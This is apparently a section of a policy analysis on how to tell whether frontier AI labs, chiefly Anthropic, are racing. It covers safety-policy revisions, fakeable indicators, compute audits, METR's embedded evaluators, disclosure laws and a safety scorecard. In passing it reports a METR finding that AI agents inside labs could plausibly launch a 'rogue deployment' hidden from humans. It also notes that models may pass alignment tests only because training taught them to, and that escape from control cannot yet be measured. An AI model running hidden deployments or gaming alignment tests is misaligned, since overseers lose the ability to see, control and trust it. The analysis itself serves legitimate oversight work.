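Labs that wrote safety rules in 2023 had to guess about models that didn't exist yet, and some of their guesses were poor. Anthropic first required a full round of tests every three months, but extended the interval to six after finding that the shorter one pushed its teams to test often instead of well. It also dropped a rule that would have required stronger safeguards for models with an early ability to copy themselves and survive on their own, because it no longer thought that level of ability was dangerous enough to need them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to adjust thresholds that a model has technically crossed when the model seems harmless. A lab that refused to adjust them would waste effort on the wrong dangers.

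But if the original rules were honest guesses, some should have been too weak. Anthropic added a weapons threshold in 2025, but since then it has mostly tightened its rules on reporting and outside review and loosened the ones that decide when it must hold a model back. Reports take staff time, while holding a model back weakens a lab's competitive position. A racing lab would want to make that trade, so ignorance does not fully excuse Anthropic's revisions.

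The argument against one lab halting alone is stronger. Anthropic says that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Gan's model gives this some support, because in it one lab's restraint only partly slows its rivals.

However, the argument depends on who would take the lead. Anthropic's closest rival in 2026 was OpenAI, which had its own framework and twice paused some of its training. Falling a few months behind OpenAI would not obviously have made the world less safe. Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It could have kept its unconditional promise until a reckless competitor appeared, but it gave the promise up in advance to prepare for a race against one. The older policy already covered that case with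 its exception for rivals without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic can loosen a safety rule and rely on the change the same day, because its policy only requires it to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If stricter rules applied at once but looser ones had to wait six months, labs could still correct bad rules but couldn't escape inconvenient ones. With that delay, the exception of July 2026 could not have covered the models in the August report, and the lower security standard of May 2025 would have come too late for the first ASL-3 model. A lab that wanted a looser rule would have to ask for it before knowing which model would need it.

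## Who can check these signs, and could a racing lab fake them?

Anyone can read a lab's safety framework and see when the lab changed it. Most of the other indicators depend at least partly on information that only the lab has. A lab that knows outsiders are watching an indicator can also try to look better on it without changing how it behaves. The table gives an example for each indicator.

| Indicator | Who can see it | How a racing lab could look cautious |
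|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Anyone can see the launch date, but only the lab knows what date it had planned | Wait a week after a rival's launch so that the release doesn't look like a response |
| Testing before release | Outside testers know what access they had | Give testers an early version for months, then sell a version they never saw |
| Compute for safety | Only the lab | Relabel research that improves its models as safety research |
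| Size of each jump | Anyone, for public models | Release a halfway model a few days before the big one |
| Decisions to hold back | Anyone can see the announcement, but only the lab knows the reason | Announce a late date for a model that isn't ready and call it a safety delay |
| Internal use | Only the lab | Count from the day all staff get a model, although one team has had it for weeks |
| Keeping safety rules | Anyone can read the rules, but checking a threshold often takes inside information | Word the thresholds so vaguely that no model clearly crosses them |

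The most informative facts are often private, such as a planned launch date or what a lab did with its chips during a delay.

Faking several indicators at once is harder than faking one. If a lab relabels capability research as safety work, the compute it reports for capability research will fall while its models keep improving quickly. That mismatch gives an auditor a reason to look more closely, though better algorithms could also cause it.

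### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Suppose 60% of cautious labs and 20% of racing labs give at least a tenth of their research compute to safety. Reaching that share has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of caution, so an observer who starts at even odds will think a lab that reaches it is 75% likely to be cautious.

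Suppose journalists and customers start ranking labs by this figure, and half of the cautious labs and half of the racing labs below a tenth relabel enough research to reach it. The share of labs reaching a tenth rises to 80% for cautious labs and 60% for racing ones, the ratio drops to about 1.3, and the observer's estimate falls to 57%. Reporting less than a tenth is still equally strong evidence of racing, because the ratio for falling short is 0.5 both before the relabelling (40% ÷ 80%) and after it (20% ÷ 40%).

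If racing labs relabel much more than cautious ones, though, a low figure such as Anthropic's 6% can become a sign of honesty.

Labs can also respond to a measure by improving their conduct. If every lab really moved a tenth of its research compute to safety, that share would no longer distinguish racing labs from cautious ones, but measuring it would have done some good.

### Auditing compute

Outsiders can't see how a lab uses its chips, so compute needs an auditor more than most indicators do. In Dean and Larsen's proposal, a third-party auditor verifies the compute figures that a lab publishes. The auditor has to confirm that the lab described its recorded jobs accurately and that no jobs are missing from the records. Comparing the recorded total with the lab's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use would help reveal missing jobs.

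The sample of about 30 projects that the lab classed as unrelated to capabilities would help with the first. Splitting a disguised project into many small ones wouldn't make the sample more likely to miss it, because the chance of drawing any of the pieces depends on how much compute they use in total. But the auditor also has to recognize the disguised work. If that work uses a tenth of the category's compute and the auditor has a 50% chance of recognizing each piece drawn, the auditor will catch the lab about 79% of the time.

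The sample is much less likely to find small amounts of disguised work. If the disguised work used 1% of the category's compute, all 30 draws would miss it about 74% of the time. But the lab would gain much less from hiding so little.

Dean and Larsen also want labs to publish the figures where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a new law with serious penalties. SB 53 already bans materially false statements about whether a large lab complies with its framework, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

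For a lab that cares only about money, a penalty works if it is larger than

gain from lying ÷ probability of getting caught.

If a month of disguised research were worth $1 billion to a lab and the auditor had a 79% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed about $1.3 billion to deter it. A false statement to investors could cost a lab far more than California's fine, because shareholders can sue over their losses. Anthropic has sold shares to the public since November 2026, so it could now include its compute figures in its financial reports.

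Liability could also make labs check themselves. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to want to be very sure that they aren't lying in these reports. The remaining risks are that executives lie anyway, that employees hide something from them, or that the figures gradually become too flattering without anyone meaning to deceive. Dean and Larsen would therefore have labs state that they are not misclassifying capability work or leaving out computing done elsewhere.

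Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing would have a 6% error even if a lab tried hard to beat the system. An audit that accurate could confirm a large shift away from capability work, but probably not a rise in safety research from 4% to 8% of compute. Their estimate is for a proposed system, so a real audit might do worse.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the closest thing so far to an audit of the private indicators. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which included training compute in each area of its work, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's performance. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

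Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from the published assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

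Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. Another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

Anthropic had even more power over a smaller METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which drew only on the company's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic probably made no redactions because a review of one document contains few secrets that would help a competitor, while a study of a lab's training data contains many. If so, labs will let evaluators publish less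 of their evidence when they look deeper.

A British parliamentary committee is now challenging the redactions. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full assessment on November 27. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter on December 4, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepts that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

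Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's refusal to publish the evidence is a weak sign of racing, because a cautious lab wouldn't want to help its rivals speed up either. Caution is a less convincing reason to refuse to share the evidence confidentially with the committee, which isn't building AI. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, or about having to share its secrets with every legislature that asked. Congress could go further than a request and subpoena the company, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested and Mowshowitz supports.

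### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team this kind of access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

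An evaluator permanently embedded in a lab could check things that one on a short visit can't. They could compare a delay with the lab's original schedule, and see when researchers first used a new model and whether they kept to a waiting period. A lab can prepare for a two-week inspection, but it would struggle to keep up a false schedule for a year in front of people who use its internal systems every day.

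Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's, because in December 2025 it set up a business group with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude, though Accenture is far too large to depend on that income.

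METR depends on Anthropic for access, though not for money, and might soften its criticism for fear of losing that access. Its record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, which a lab looking for a friendly reviewer probably wouldn't have done.

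However, Anthropic still chooses which evaluators get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026) records that on December 3 the British government told Parliament that AISI continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment and has a strong relationship with Anthropic. Both can be true if AISI tests many leading models but not all of them. Outsiders should therefore track the evaluators a lab turns down as well as those it announces.

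Other labs have also let evaluators see private information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private details of how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR lists Amazon as another past partner in its risk assessments but does not list xAI.

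Taking part in one study is a smaller commitment than hosting a permanent team. Amodei describes Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators as unilateral. The White House accord commits the other major American labs to an independent auditor or evaluator, but that person could have far less access than an employee.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may also score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass such tests. These are serious problems for certifying that a model is safe, but smaller ones for judging whether a lab is racing. An auditor with the right records can check when a training run started, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human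 control.

### What labs have to disclose

Several laws require labs to publish safety information. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act covers developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and they can use its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

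The White House accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

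| Rules | What the public sees | What officials or the board see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, plus a report on each new frontier model with a summary of its risks and any role outside evaluators played | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Similar documents | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of the training data, and shortened safety documents in some cases | Each model's total training compute, a full safety framework, detailed risk reports and serious incidents |
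| White House accord | No public reporting in any of the four layers | Results of internal and external audits |

These rules help most with checking whether a lab follows its own safety framework. SB 53 requires a large lab to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and explain the reason. A lab can still loosen a commitment just before a model would trigger it, but it has to disclose the change.

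The rules leave much about the other indicators hidden. They don't require a lab to publish how it divides its compute between safety and capability research, when it had planned to release a model, or why it delayed a training run. European officials can see how much compute went into a particular model, but that total doesn't show how much the lab used for safety. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but a lab can describe those risks without revealing how much its unreleased models speed up its research. The EU code is the only one of the four that recommends how long testing should last, and the public usually can't check whether a lab followed that recommendation.

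SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training methods improve, labs can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so dangerous models could fall below a fixed threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law with a threshold of 10²⁵, for companies above a certain size. These companies would have to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review. The proposal's summary doesn't mention compute shares or planned launch dates, so whether the public learned about them would probably depend on what the evaluators looked for and could publish.

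### The AI Safety Index

Scorecards combine many disclosures into a grade for each lab. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and six areas of safety practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators. They relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, plus a survey that only five companies completed.

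The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. No company did better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral received Fs. The industry was weakest on existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity as a whole.

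The index measures what labs document more than what they do. A published test result is evidence that a lab ran the test, but reviewers working mainly from public documents can't see whether the lab cut its testing short to match a rival's launch. The three companies with Fs were also among the four that didn't answer the survey. They may have weak safety practices, or better ones that they don't disclose. Secrecy is a mild warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a lab takes no precautions.

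A racing lab can also earn a high grade. Anthropic ranked first less than five months after it revised its safety policy to remove its promise to pause. The ranking may be fair, because Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most of its competitors do. But a lab can publish excellent risk reports and still let its rivals determine how fast it moves. Reviewers would need private records that labs rarely share to detect this.

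The Future of Life Institute wants the grades to put reputational pressure on companies to raise their standards. If it succeeds, labs will have more reason to produce whatever documents the reviewers reward, and a good grade will become less informative (Goodhart's law). The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is already less than half a letter grade, too small to show which of them is racing. The Fs are more useful, at least as warning signs.
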